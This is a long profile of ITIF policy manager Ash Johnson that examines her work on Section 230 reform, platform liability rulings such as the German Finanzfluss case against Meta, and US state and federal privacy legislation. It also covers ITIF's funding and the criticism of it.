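# Ash (Ashley) Johnson of ITIF: career, policy work and views on AI

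## Career and role at ITIF

Ash Johnson is a technology policy analyst in Washington, D.C., and a senior policy manager at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a nonprofit think tank. She writes about online services' legal responsibility for what users post, data privacy, children's safety online and some questions about artificial intelligence. Her ITIF staff biography, *Ash Johnson*, also lists security, online government services and accessibility for people with disabilities among her topics.

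She published as Ashley Johnson until about 2024. ITIF still used that name at the top of her *Publications* list in May 2024. Ash Johnson's ITIF biography is now at the old web address, which links both bylines to the same person.

### From Software.org to ITIF

Johnson earned a bachelor's degree in sociology from Brigham Young University and then a master's in security policy from George Washington University. The Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI) and the manufacturing magazine IndustryWeek both list these degrees, without dates, in short biographies titled *Ashley Johnson* from her earlier years at ITIF.

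Before ITIF, Johnson worked at Software.org: the BSA Foundation, on diversity in the tech industry and on education in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Her work there was more about who gets into technology jobs than about how to regulate the companies. Software.org is a research nonprofit that describes itself as independent and nonpartisan, but it has close ties to BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade association that calls itself the leading advocate for the software industry before governments. Software.org's president, Victoria Espinel, is also BSA's chief executive, according to Silicon Flatirons' biography *Victoria Espinel*.

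No known source gives the date she joined ITIF or her own account of how she came to technology policy, but her signed statements show her job title at the time. She was a research analyst on December 2, 2020, when she responded to President Trump's threat to veto the annual defense bill unless it repealed Section 230. That 1996 law generally shields online services in the United States from liability for third-party content and for their decisions to remove content. In ITIF's *Lame-Duck Repeal of Section 230 Would Damage Free Speech and Innovation* (2020), she called the plan "a terrible idea" but granted that there were good reasons to consider updating the law.

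Johnson was a policy analyst by late February 2021, and ITIF (2021) still gave her that title on March 24 in a statement ahead of a House hearing on disinformation. By December 1 she was a senior policy analyst, the title under which she signed ITIF's *Section 230 Hearing Demonstrates the Deep Partisan Divide on Online Speech Issues* (2021). She complained there that Republicans and Democrats were pulling the law in contradictory directions. The date of her promotion to senior policy manager is less clear. ITIF's 2026 staff list includes her and one colleague, Hodan Omaar, under that title.

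Her first promotion came just as Section 230 took over the technology debate in Washington. In *The Ins and Outs of the Section 230 Debate* (2021), an ITIF podcast interview with Johnson and her colleague Ellysse Dick, ITIF's then president Robert Atkinson joked that people in Washington could think about only one technology issue at a time, and that it was now Section 230, after net neutrality, privacy and facial recognition. Dick, who worked on augmented and virtual reality, described herself as the content moderation nerd and Johnson as "the 230 nerd".

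Johnson and her co-host launched a podcast, *Ellysse and Ashley Break the Internet*, the same week that ITIF released a series of reports on Section 230. In the trailer, Johnson said that she led ITIF's research on intermediary liability. In a later episode, *How Section 230 Shapes Content Moderation*, she is still a "Research Analyst", probably because the hosts recorded it before her promotion. The series ran to 12 episodes. ITIF lists among the guests Jessica Ashooh, Reddit's director of policy; Aaron Mackey of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group; and Elisa D'Amico, who co-founded a project giving free legal help to victims of nonconsensual pornography. The episode titles tend to emphasize the law's benefits, such as promoting competition and safeguarding civil liberties. But the hosts gave a full episode to Andrew Bolson, a privacy lawyer who wanted to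 change the law, and they closed their interviews by asking whether to keep, amend or repeal it.

### Intermediary liability and federal preemption

Nearly everything Johnson has written involves two legal ideas. One is intermediary liability, an online service's legal responsibility for what its users post. For example, if a customer posts a false and damaging review of a restaurant, the customer may be legally liable for it. Intermediary liability concerns whether the review site is liable too.

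On ITIF's podcast in February 2021, Johnson explained the two main provisions of Section 230, the US law on platforms' liability for user content. Under the first, platforms are not liable for their users' content "in most cases". The second protects them when they remove, in good faith, material they consider harmful or objectionable. Because the law covers both leaving a post up and taking it down, people who want less moderation and people who want more both criticize it.

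Johnson wants Congress to preempt state laws on the Internet. Under federal preemption, federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. In a February 2024 article, *How Congress Can Foster a Digital Single Market in America*, she argued that states were creating "patchworks" of rules on privacy and content moderation that confuse consumers and make compliance harder. She and ITIF use "patchwork" to mean a set of differing state laws on one subject, all of which a company must follow if it does business nationwide. Preemption would replace these laws with one rule, but it could also eliminate state protections stronger than the federal ones, and much of the opposition to it stems from that risk.

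### What ITIF argues for and who pays for it

Atkinson founded ITIF in 2006 and led it for twenty years. Daniel Castro took over on May 4, 2026 (ITIF, 2026). He had joined in 2007 and wrote reports on Section 230 with Johnson in 2021. ITIF calls itself nonpartisan, and its website quotes praise from members of Congress in both parties.

In its statement of principles, ITIF says that innovation is "almost always a force for good" and that public policy should "almost always err on the side of spurring innovation". It wants economic policy to raise income per person, chiefly through growth rather than redistribution. It supports regulation that serves a reasonable public goal with as little harm to innovation as possible, and believes regulation should apply to companies of every size. That last condition puts ITIF at odds with many bills aimed at "Big Tech", which often apply only to the largest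 firms.

ITIF wants government to fund research and support particular industries, so its position is not quite libertarian. It takes credit for the idea behind a regional innovation program in the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chipmaking. It is also wary of basing policy on individual rights. It considers measures that put the self-interest of consumers, workers or shareholders above the broader public interest "almost always harmful to the greater good". An analyst who starts from this view will ask what burdens a new privacy right places on everyone else, a question many privacy advocates would not put first.

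Some of ITIF's work defends the largest technology companies. ITIF's *Big Tech Policy* page describes its Aegis Project, which opposes laws at home and abroad that would weaken the competitive position of major American technology firms, arguing that the country needs them to compete with China. In a report on the same theme, ITIF (2025) dismissed the current criticism of these companies as "voguish" and superficial. The Aegis page names Atkinson and David Moschella, a nonresident senior fellow, but not Johnson, whose own work deals with particular laws more than with the standing of the companies.

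Many of the companies also fund it. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists 61 donors that gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year: 55 companies and trade associations, five foundations and one anonymous donor. They include Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, the AI company Anthropic and the chipmaker NVIDIA. The other companies and trade associations come from industries as varied as pharmaceuticals, telecommunications, railroads and entertainment. Other foundations have given money in the past. Hewlett Foundation's *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation* records a two-year grant of $100,000 in November 2020 for general support and to help ITIF hire a fellow in cybersecurity and technology policy.

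Critics see a conflict of interest in ITIF's funding. In June 2021 ITIF and 12 other groups wrote to the House Judiciary Committee to oppose two antitrust bills, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act and the Ending Platform Monopolies Act. The groups argued that the bills would degrade services that hundreds of millions of Americans use. Gizmodo's *Here’s Who Funds the Tech Think Tanks* responded that the letter did not mention that every signatory took money, in some way, from companies the bills would regulate, though it conceded that one of the 13, Americans for Prosperity, had no outright ties to them. ITIF's own list of supporters included Amazon, Facebook and Google. The article does not mention Johnson.

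ITIF maintains that donors do not decide its conclusions. It points to its internal code of ethics, which includes editorial independence, and to a seal of transparency from Candid, an organization that collects information on nonprofits. ITIF also publishes its donors' names, which counts in its favor, but the list omits amounts, so a reader cannot tell whether Meta gave $11,000 or a hundred times that. It is also hard for an outsider to test a code of ethics that ITIF itself enforces.

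Gizmodo also establishes only that the money exists, not that it changed anyone's mind. ITIF's principles would lead it to oppose most of these bills anyway, and companies have good reason to fund a think tank that already agrees with them. Still, ITIF's positions also overlap with its donors' interests on Johnson's own subjects. In June 2026 ITIF filed a brief, which it lists among Johnson's publications, against immediate enforcement of a Texas law on app stores. Apple and Alphabet, which run the two largest app stores, are both donors. One of the groups challenging the law was NetChoice, a trade association that Gizmodo had described in 2021 as backed by Amazon, Facebook and Google. These ties are relevant context for the brief, but they don't make its legal argument wrong.

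### Reports, filings and public appearances

Johnson's longest pieces are reports. *The State of Privacy* (June 3, 2026) draws lessons from existing state laws for a national privacy law. She followed it on July 29 with a comparison of three federal privacy bills. She also writes short commentaries on current news. Her *Publications* page at ITIF lists October 2026 commentaries on a German court ruling that held Meta liable for fraudulent advertisements and on the public backlash against Flock, whose cameras read license plates. She attributed the backlash more to distrust of AI and of federal law enforcement than to the cameras themselves.

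A good part of her work consists of written comments for government consultations. In March 2024 she commented on the Federal Trade Commission's proposed changes to its children's privacy rule, and supported most of them. Many of her recent filings have been to bodies outside the United States. Between May and October 2026 she wrote to a British government department, Canada's privacy commissioner and, on a single day, two committees of the Australian parliament. She was already interested in other countries' rules before then. Benton Institute's *Ashley Johnson*, a list of her articles kept by a communications policy nonprofit, includes one attacking the Biden administration's Declaration for the Future of the Internet as an invitation to the European Union to "dictate global policy".

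She has also contributed to amicus briefs, which are written arguments to a court from someone who is not a party to the case. One was a joint brief filed in February 2024 with the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a dispute over California's online design rules for children. The Texas app store brief went to the Supreme Court. ITIF files these comments and briefs in its own name to state its position. They are evidence of what Johnson works on and is willing to put her name to, but weaker evidence of her personal views than a signed article or an interview.

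Panels make up most of her public appearances. ITIF's *Events & Presentations* page lists her at a discussion of police technology in January 2023 and commenting the next month on the Supreme Court's oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a Section 230 case. That May, she and a colleague, Gillian Diebold, moderated sessions on AI in education and children's privacy at a conference of the advertising industry's self-regulatory body for children. In March 2025, she spoke on children's online safety at a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy event. She also takes part in ITIF's emerging technology seminars for congressional and federal staff, *Tech Policy 101* in the fall and *Tech Policy 202* in the spring, most recently in March 2026. The seminars give ITIF direct access to the people who draft legislation, and because they are closed to the public, outsiders cannot check what its analysts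 say there.

Johnson appears in the press mostly through short quotations. ITIF lists TIME, The Washington Post, NPR, the BBC and Bloomberg among the outlets that have carried her views. In an early example from December 3, 2020, ITIF's *Trump's Misleading Claims About Section 230 Could Last Beyond His Showdown* (2020) quoted her warning that services without the liability shield would have to remove "controversial forms of speech, including unpopular political views". Outlets sometimes publish an ITIF statement with little added. On March 25, 2021, WRAL TechWire's *Section 230 that protects social media, tech firms needs reform* (2021) reproduced her statement of the day before, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Groups Stand Fast With Section 230, Algorithmic Reform, Broadband Funding* (2021) opened with the same text. WRAL TechWire presented ITIF as calling for reform of the law, while Broadband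 Breakfast presented it as "doubling down" on the law's importance. Johnson had said both that the law remained instrumental and that users would benefit from more accountability.

Johnson does not appear to have testified in person before a legislature. Her fall 2026 entries on ITIF's *Testimonies & Filings* page, which lists both oral testimony and written submissions, are the two written Australian comments. Her biography mentions no testimony, whereas Atkinson has testified to Congress more than 30 times, according to ITIF's *Robert D. Atkinson*. Her statements on the 2021 House hearings were press releases, not evidence to the committee. The Johnson who testified on Section 230 before the Senate Commerce Committee on March 18, 2026, was Nadine Farid Johnson, policy director of the Knight First Amendment Institute (*Written Testimony of Nadine Farid Johnson*, 2026).

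## Platform liability and content moderation

### How Section 230 works

Section 230 grew out of two lawsuits against early online services. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court treated CompuServe like a bookstore and found it not liable for an allegedly defamatory newsletter on one of its forums, because the company did not know what the newsletter contained. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court held Prodigy liable as the publisher of a user's post because the company had content guidelines, filtering software and moderators. A service that moderated its forums therefore ran a greater legal risk than one that did not. Johnson and Castro (2021), in *Overview of Section 230*, explain that Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden wrote the law to remove that added risk.

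Subsection (c)(1) protects services and users that leave content up by not treating them as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Subsection (c)(2) protects them when they remove content, but only if they act in good faith. Many proposals to change the law would add a good-faith condition to subsection (c)(1), which currently has none.

Courts apply Section 230(c)(1) if the defendant is a provider or user of an online service, someone else created the content, and the lawsuit treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of that content. If a restaurant sues a review site over a customer's false review, all three conditions are met and the judge dismisses the case. If the site helped write the review, the suit can go ahead. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a housing site lost its protection because it required users to disclose information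 that made housing discrimination possible.

Section 230 does not block federal criminal cases or intellectual property claims. Since Congress passed a pair of bills known as FOSTA-SESTA in 2018, it has not blocked sex-trafficking claims either. States can enforce their own laws only if those laws are consistent with Section 230.

Much of Section 230's practical value comes from ending lawsuits early. Johnson and Castro cite a cost report which found that a start-up spends up to $3,000 before anyone files a complaint and $15,000 to $80,000 to get a case dismissed. Without Section 230, more cases would reach discovery, where the two sides exchange evidence, and cost $100,000 to $500,000 or more. Johnson and Castro also cite a study, sponsored by a trade group of Internet companies, which estimated that the United States could lose 4.25 million jobs and $440 million in output within a decade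 without strong liability protections. The $440 million is probably a misprint for $440 billion, since it comes to only about $100 per lost job.

### Which criticisms Johnson and Castro accept

In February 2021, ITIF published five reports on Section 230 by Johnson and Daniel Castro, then its vice president. In one of them, *Fact Checking the Critiques of Section 230*, Johnson and Castro (2021) rated ten common criticisms of the law. They called four "illegitimate", four "mostly illegitimate", one "somewhat legitimate" and one "legitimate". These ratings are harsher than their introduction, where they wrote that most of the critics' arguments had a basis in legitimate concerns.

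Johnson and Castro fully accepted one criticism of Section 230, that it hinders state law enforcement. At the time, 46 states had laws against revenge porn, the sharing of sexual images without the subject's consent, but it was not a federal crime. Section 230 kept states from using those laws against websites that merely hosted the images. Johnson and Castro still opposed an exception for state criminal law, because services would face 50 different criminal codes and one state could in effect set national policy. They wanted Congress to create federal crimes instead. Section 230 has never blocked enforcement of federal criminal law. Congress made revenge porn a federal crime in the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025.

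They found some merit in the complaint that Section 230(c)(1) protects services acting in bad faith. Their examples included Backpage, a classified advertising site that allegedly set its posting rules to protect sex traffickers, and Dirty World, a gossip site that invited users to submit "dirt". Courts cited Section 230 in dismissing lawsuits against both.

They rejected the claim that the law is a gift to Big Tech. Wikipedia, news sites with comment sections and people who forward emails all benefit from it, and large companies can afford lawsuits that would close small ones. They also opposed removing protection only from the largest services, because revenge porn sites are small and would keep their immunity, and a growing start-up would have a reason to sell to a bigger company before reaching the threshold.

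Critics also ask why a website should escape liability when a magazine that printed the same words would not. Johnson and Castro answered that no magazine handles 500 million submissions a day, as Twitter then did. That is a good argument against expecting a service to check every post in advance, but a weaker defense of a service that ignores a specific complaint.

### Good faith and a voluntary safe harbor

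In ITIF's *Proposals to Reform Section 230* (2021), Johnson and Castro recommended adding the words "acting in good faith" to Section 230(c)(1). They left the phrase's meaning largely to the courts but said a service should not qualify if it negligently lets illegal material spread, deliberately profits from it or designs its product to encourage it. They added that a court might also find bad faith if a service deliberately fails to enforce its own ban on unlawful content.

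They argued that this change alone would make nuisance lawsuits harder to dismiss. A service would have to show both that someone else wrote the post and that it had acted in good faith, and the expense could lead it to restrict what users may publish. They therefore paired the change with a voluntary safe harbor, which would limit the financial liability of services that follow "standard industry measures" against illegal activity. Companies, civil society and government would develop the measures together. The Department of Commerce would certify the process but could not choose the measures, so that no administration could use them to, for example, ban end-to-end encryption. A service would prove compliance through an outside audit. Courts could still order it to remove content.

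Johnson and Castro thought a safe harbor alone would raise regulatory costs and give regulators too much control over speech. They wrote that the safe harbor and the good-faith rule would fix each other's weaknesses, but the safe harbor seems to help the rule more than the rule helps it. The safe harbor makes the good-faith rule less costly for defendants, but its own design, which is voluntary and limits the government's role, is what restrains regulators. A limit on damages also does not end a case sooner, although it gives people less reason to bring a weak one. In their report on the critiques, Johnson and Castro had suggested fixing the problem more directly by making the plaintiff prove bad faith.

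Other reformers would ask more of platforms than Johnson and Castro do. The International Center for Law & Economics' *A Path Forward for Section 230 Reform* proposes a duty of care, overseen by a regulator, that would require platforms to adopt reasonable moderation practices for illegal content. Under Johnson and Castro's plan, a service that acts in good faith could ignore the industry measures and keep its immunity.

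### Incentives and remedies for victims

The law professor Mary Anne Franks argues that Section 230 rewards the wrong people. "Good Samaritan" laws protect bystanders who try to help in an emergency. Franks writes that the tech industry has won the same protection for services that do nothing, or that profit from the emergency, and that this encourages harmful acts. Johnson and Castro quote William Barr, attorney general under Trump, who said that criminal prosecution reaches only the most serious conduct, while the threat of civil lawsuits can push a whole industry to make its products safer.

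Johnson and Castro replied that mainstream platforms already have strong reasons to remove harmful material, because it damages their reputation and drives away advertisers and users. They conceded that these incentives have little effect on sites built around abuse, and pointed to law enforcement instead. The Federal Trade Commission shut down the revenge porn site MyEx in 2018 and fined its operators $2 million, and the Justice Department seized Backpage the same year, before FOSTA-SESTA became law. But both cases depended on the government choosing to act, and victims cannot force it to.

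*Herrick v. Grindr* (2018) is the hardest case in their report. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend made fake profiles of him on Grindr, a dating app, and gave out his location. Over ten months, more than 1,400 men came to his home and workplace expecting sex. Herrick complained to Grindr 50 times and received one automated email. He sued, and the court dismissed the case because of Section 230. The lawyer Carrie Goldberg argues that such early dismissals deny plaintiffs the chance to present evidence.

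Johnson and Castro said that one of the most compelling reasons to change the law was the need for platforms to take reasonable steps against such harm. But they rated the criticism that Section 230 undermines equal protection "mostly illegitimate". They acknowledged that abuse falls hardest on marginalized groups, but argued that platforms trying to avoid liability would also remove those groups' controversial speech first. They had some evidence that platforms overreact to liability. After FOSTA-SESTA, Craigslist closed its personals section, and some storage and messaging services removed legal adult material.

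Their reforms would have only partly helped Herrick. A judge could well have found that Grindr did not act in good faith when it ignored 50 complaints, and let the case proceed. But Johnson and Castro did not want the safe harbor to include a takedown requirement or to depend on whether a service knew about illegal content. If Grindr had passed an audit of its general practices, it could have limited what it owed Herrick, though a court could still have ordered it to remove the profiles. New federal crimes would give prosecutors more power but would not necessarily compensate anyone.

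Johnson remains wary of private lawsuits. In *Comments to Australia’s Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications*, Johnson and Ambrose (2026) objected to letting individuals sue under a proposed "digital duty of care", arguing that this leads to frivolous cases.

### Political speech and the push for repeal

In early 2021, soon after the attack on the US Capitol, much of the partisan anger at Section 230 was about platforms removing conservative posts or leaving up hate speech and disinformation. Johnson and Castro argued that no change to the law could satisfy both parties. Most of the disputed speech is also legal, and the First Amendment gives private platforms the right to carry or refuse it. In ITIF's announcement of the reports, Johnson called the matter "a separate debate" about the First Amendment and social norms.

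The separation is not complete, because she also argues that weakening Section 230 would lead platforms to remove political speech, but it explains why her reforms don't address political bias. She and Castro took up the subject in a later report, responding to what they called a "crisis of legitimacy" in content moderation. According to Next TV's *Tech Group ITIF Offers Plan to Tackle Content Moderation ‘Crisis’*, they argued that social media companies could not solve all of these problems alone.

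Johnson used the same reasoning when she warned about Trump's repeal plan in December 2020. Trump wanted repeal because he thought platforms were silencing conservatives, but she expected repeal to make platforms remove more political speech.

Later plans to repeal Section 230 have come from both parties and set a deadline. In May 2024 Cathy McMorris Rodgers and Frank Pallone, the Republican chair and senior Democrat of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, proposed ending the law on December 31, 2025, so that Congress and the companies would have to agree on a replacement. Congress did not pass the proposal. In December 2025 five Republican and five Democratic senators introduced the Sunset Section 230 Act, which would repeal the law two years after enactment. Senator Dick Durbin's office said the bill was meant to let people harmed online sue companies (*Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill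 To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies*, 2025). Lindsey Graham, the lead sponsor, said that Section 230 protects social media companies from "the people whose lives they destroy" (Office of Senator Lindsey Graham, *Graham Leads Bill to Sunset Section 230 Immunity, Protect Americans Online*, 2025).

A deadline addresses part of the case against repeal by giving Congress time to write a better law. But if Congress fails, courts would go back to the *Cubby* and *Prodigy* decisions, under which moderating content creates liability. Johnson and Castro warned of this outcome in 2021 and argued that even if Congress also overturned those precedents, large platforms would adapt but smaller ones might not.

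The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and is still at the committee stage, according to *Sunset Section 230 Act*, a page on the bill-tracking site PolicySoup. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

Courts have found companies liable even with Section 230 in place. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that design features of Meta's platforms and YouTube had harmed a young user, and Meta lost a consumer safety case in New Mexico. In ITIF's *Social Media Trials Signal Need for Federal Children's Online Safety Legislation* (2026), Johnson called litigation "an inefficient and inconsistent way" to set policy and blamed Congress for leaving a policy vacuum. The sponsors of the sunset bill want repeal to allow more lawsuits, but the verdicts weaken their claim that victims cannot sue, at least over a product's design.

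### Ranking algorithms and the German ruling on Meta

Johnson has defended recommendation algorithms since the 2021 reports. The comedian Sacha Baron Cohen had argued that "freedom of speech is not freedom of reach", meaning that platforms should be responsible for harmful posts they promote to millions of people. Johnson and Castro called this criticism illegitimate, writing that a search engine that did not rank its results would be nearly useless and that platforms could not review everything they display. The US Supreme Court left open whether Section 230 covers recommendations when it ruled in *Gonzalez v. Google* in May 2023.

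On September 16, 2026, the Frankfurt Regional Court went against her view by holding Meta liable for fake profiles and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The fakes used the name and logo of Finanzfluss, a German financial education company, and the face of its co-founder, Thomas Kehl, to draw people into WhatsApp groups promoting fraudulent investments. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta faces up to 250,000 euro fine per fake Finanzfluss ad* that the court ordered Meta to stop distributing the fakes, disclose their reach and revenue, and pay damages. The judgment is not final.

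Meta relied on Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which exempts a service from liability for illegal content it hosts as long as it does not know about the content, or removes it quickly once it does. Meta argued that it was a neutral host. The court disagreed, because Meta's ad auctions and feed algorithms decide what each user sees. The court drew on *Coyote*, a June 2026 ruling by the EU's top court. According to *Meta, Scam Ads and the Shrinking Scope of the Hosting Exemption* (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026), that ruling means that a platform whose algorithm determines how, and in what order, users' content spreads has control over the content and loses the exemption.

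Johnson (2026), in *European Courts Set a Dangerous Precedent for Platform Liability*, wants to keep the rule that a platform is liable only if it knew about particular illegal content, for example from a notice, and failed to remove it quickly. She argues that ranking is automatic, so it does not show that anyone at Meta knew what an ad contained. Treating ranking as proof of knowledge would in effect require platforms to know about all the illegal material on their services. Platforms might respond by abandoning personalized ads, which would hurt small businesses with small marketing budgets. She argues that enforcement should target the fraudsters, because punishing Meta does not deter them.

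Others share her concern about the reasoning. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) called the shift in *Coyote* dangerous because it equates organizing content with controlling it. FitzGerald (2026) argues in *Zombie Formalism in Luxembourg* that the ruling "quietly guts" Europe's equivalent of Section 230. Nearly every large platform ranks content, so the exemption could cover very few of them.

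The facts of the case are less favorable to Meta than Johnson's article suggests. Stan (2026) writes in *German court rules Meta liable for scam ads on Facebook and Instagram* that Finanzfluss reported nearly 260 violations in August 2024 alone and that some posts stayed up for as long as 62 days, neither of which Johnson mentions. Meta had notice of those posts, so a knowledge test might also have made it liable for the slow removals. That test would have done less about the new fakes that appeared almost every day, because each needed a new report. Finanzfluss had to assign a full-time employee to the job. In 2021, Johnson and Castro had described this "Whac-A-Mole" problem as a weakness of laws that require removal after notice.

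Meta's finances also complicate the argument that advertising gives platforms a reason to keep harmful content off their sites. Baneke and colleagues cite internal documents, obtained by Reuters, in which Meta projected that about 10% of its annual revenue, or $16 billion, came from ads for scams and illegal goods. Meta removed a suspected scam ad only when its systems indicated fraud with 95% certainty. Because the harmful content is the advertising itself, Meta has a financial incentive to keep it. Pursuing the fraudsters would not change that incentive, and Johnson does not explain how a victim would find them.

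The European knowledge test that Johnson defends is stricter than the American rule. US courts have generally held that Section 230 protects a service even when it knows that a post is illegal. In 2021 Johnson and Castro warned that liability based on knowledge could lead services to remove lawful speech, or to monitor less to avoid learning about illegal posts. Johnson seems to regard the test as a workable compromise in Europe and much better than liability for ranking.

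### Recommendation algorithms and radicalization

Johnson made a similar case to an Australian parliamentary inquiry into radicalization in October 2026. MacroBusiness' *Albanese blames algorithms for Australia's ills* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had told parliament that algorithms drive people to "more and more extreme positions". In *Comments to Australia's Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security*, Johnson and Kertai (2026) accepted that recommendation algorithms raise "legitimate policy challenges" for radicalization. But they opposed banning or discouraging personalized recommendations, because that would also remove their benefits. They wanted users to have more control over what they see and supported "appropriate transparency" and independent research into the risks.

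This is a softer position than the one in 2021, when Johnson and Castro dismissed the complaint about amplification outright. It also leaves open how much control users should have. The Australian campaign group Teach Us Consent wanted recommendation feeds to be off unless users opt in. That gives users control, but it would probably also reduce the use of algorithms, an outcome Johnson wants to avoid. In 2021 she and Castro opposed an American bill that would have removed Section 230 protection from services that personalize feeds without users' consent. In November 2026, Australia's parliament passed online safety laws that include an algorithm feature, according to Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026).

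## Privacy and children's online safety

### What Johnson takes from state privacy laws

The United States has no general federal law on how businesses may use personal data, though separate laws cover health and financial records. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), passed in 1998, requires a parent's consent before an online service collects data from a user it knows to be under 13. Since 2018, states have filled much of the remaining gap with their own laws. Johnson compared 21 broad state laws in ITIF's *The State of Privacy* (2026) and recommended that Congress replace all of them with one national law built largely from their common features.

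All the state laws let consumers see the data a company holds on them, move it to another service and delete it, and all but Iowa's and Utah's let them correct it. Companies can generally use ordinary data until the consumer objects (an opt-out), but in 18 states they need permission first (an opt-in) for sensitive data such as health conditions, religion or precise location. State attorneys general enforce the laws. Only California lets consumers sue, and only over certain data breaches.

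Johnson would keep this two-level system of consent, but she disagrees with the states on other rules. Twenty of the 21 laws bar companies from collecting more data than they need (data minimization) and limit the reuse of data for new purposes. She would drop both rules, because companies often can't tell in advance which data will turn out to be valuable. She would also guarantee companies time to fix a violation before they face a penalty. Ten states guarantee this, while the other 11 leave it to the enforcers, including five that used to guarantee it.

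Twelve states provide for a universal opt-out, which lets consumers refuse all covered data transfers at once. Johnson opposes it because she thinks people would restrict sharing broadly without considering the wider effects, and free services would lose advertising revenue. But consumers can already opt out company by company, so her objection is in effect that the universal version makes the right too easy to use.

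### The SECURE Data Act and earlier federal bills

Representative John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced the SECURE Data Act on April 21, 2026, according to Paul Weiss' *The SECURE Data Act*. Johnson supports it. In ITIF's *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* (2026), she compared it with the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) of 2022 and the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA) of 2024. Neither earlier bill got a House floor vote, according to the law firm Wiley's *SECURE Act*.

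The SECURE Data Act, ADPPA and APRA would all give consumers the rights to see, move, correct and delete their data. Only ADPPA and APRA would make a company pass correction and deletion requests on to third parties that had received the data. These two older bills also have stricter data minimization rules and would create a universal opt-out, whereas the SECURE Data Act would only require a study of one. The SECURE Data Act would fully preempt state privacy laws, while ADPPA and APRA list exceptions that Johnson thinks defeat the purpose of preemption.

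The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general would enforce all three bills. ADPPA and APRA would also allow some private lawsuits, while the SECURE Data Act would allow none. Johnson's main evidence against private lawsuits comes from those filed under an Illinois law on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans. In ITIF's *Maintaining a Light-Touch Approach to Data Protection in the United States* (2022), she and Castro counted 163 class actions under that law from 2008 to 2018 and more than 300 in 2019, after courts ruled that plaintiffs did not have to show harm.

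ADPPA included a provision meant to prevent a similar surge in lawsuits. Before suing, people would have had to notify the FTC and their state attorney general, and they could not have sued if either took up the case. Johnson and Castro replied that the remaining suits would probably be meritless, since the government had declined to pursue them. That doesn't follow, because an agency may decline a case for lack of staff. Johnson herself wrote in August 2026 that state attorneys general could step in if the FTC lacked the time or resources to investigate.

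In her comparison, she says all three bills allow 180 days to fix violations. This is doubtful for ADPPA, because in 2022 she and Castro described its right to fix violations as limited and lasting 45 days.

### What the cost estimates measure

Johnson and Castro wrote in a 2022 report that a federal privacy law modeled on California's or on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation would cost about $122 billion a year, and a narrower law about $6 billion. The figures come from 2019 ITIF research that added up estimates for audits, deletion requests, lawsuits and other costs. About 85% of the larger total comes from two estimates: $71 billion in value lost because companies have less data to work with, and $32.9 billion from less effective advertising. The total for the narrower law includes no cost for either, so these two estimates account for most of the difference. The calculation leaves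 out the benefits of privacy to consumers. The SECURE Data Act includes data minimization, which ITIF counts among the causes of the $71 billion loss, so the act would presumably cost more than $6 billion by the same accounting.

*The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws*, a January 2022 ITIF report by Castro and other colleagues, gives a larger estimate: 50 different state laws would cost businesses outside the states that passed them $1 trillion over ten years. The researchers counted each state's privacy restrictions from 2003 to 2021, gave more weight to industries that spend more on software per worker, and compared the result with industry earnings. Each additional restriction was associated with a 0.39% fall in earnings. The researchers then assumed that all 50 states would pass privacy laws within 15 years. Only 21 had broad ones by mid-2026, so the $1 trillion is not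 an estimate of what today's laws cost. ITIF describes this kind of analysis as a rough projection.

### Waiting for another Congress and overriding stronger state laws

Johnson argues that Congress should act now because neither party can pass a privacy law alone. In ITIF's *Waiting for a Better Congress on Data Privacy Won't Work* (July 2026), she wrote that Republicans needed Democratic votes despite their majority, and that Democrats would need Republican votes even if they won the midterm elections. She asked Democrats to look to state laws rather than European ones, and Republicans to accept stronger protections that would not complicate compliance. She also defended the bill's data minimization rule as a compromise, although her June report had recommended having no such rule. She seems willing to accept it to get a national law.

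Her argument shows that a law needs support from both parties, but not that this bill can get it. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution wrote in *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round* (2026) that the draft departs from earlier bipartisan attempts and deepens the divide on key issues. The bill was still pending in late July 2026. Like the bill to repeal Section 230, it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it.

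The main objection is that a weak federal law would override stronger state ones. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *America Needs a Strong Privacy Law* contrasts the bill with Maryland's law, which limits collection to what a company needs to provide the product a customer asked for. The bill and most states require only that collection be "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary", generally for purposes the company has disclosed. A flashlight app that disclosed it was collecting location data for advertising might pass that test but would probably fail Maryland's.

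Several states have banned some data sales instead of requiring consent. Maryland, Connecticut, Virginia and Oregon have banned the sale of precise location data, according to Bloomberg Government's *California No Longer Standard-Setter on Privacy* (2026). New Jersey banned the sale of all sensitive data on June 30, according to Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026). The SECURE Data Act would probably replace these bans with a requirement to ask for consent.

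Johnson (2026), in *State Privacy Laws Show the SECURE Data Act's Merits and Political Appeal*, replied that "stronger-sounding provisions" do not necessarily produce better outcomes, and that the realistic alternative to the bill is more fragmentation. This argument is persuasive for people in the 29 states without a broad privacy law, who would gain new rights, but it offers little to people in Maryland. Congress could help both groups by setting a minimum and letting states add to it, but companies would still face the differing state rules that Johnson wants to end. Her claim of a consensus among the states is also becoming less accurate. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *FPF on the Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights*, agrees that the bill largely follows the common state model, but notes that several states have since expanded their protections for health data, minors'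 data and location.

### Parental controls and the "child flag"

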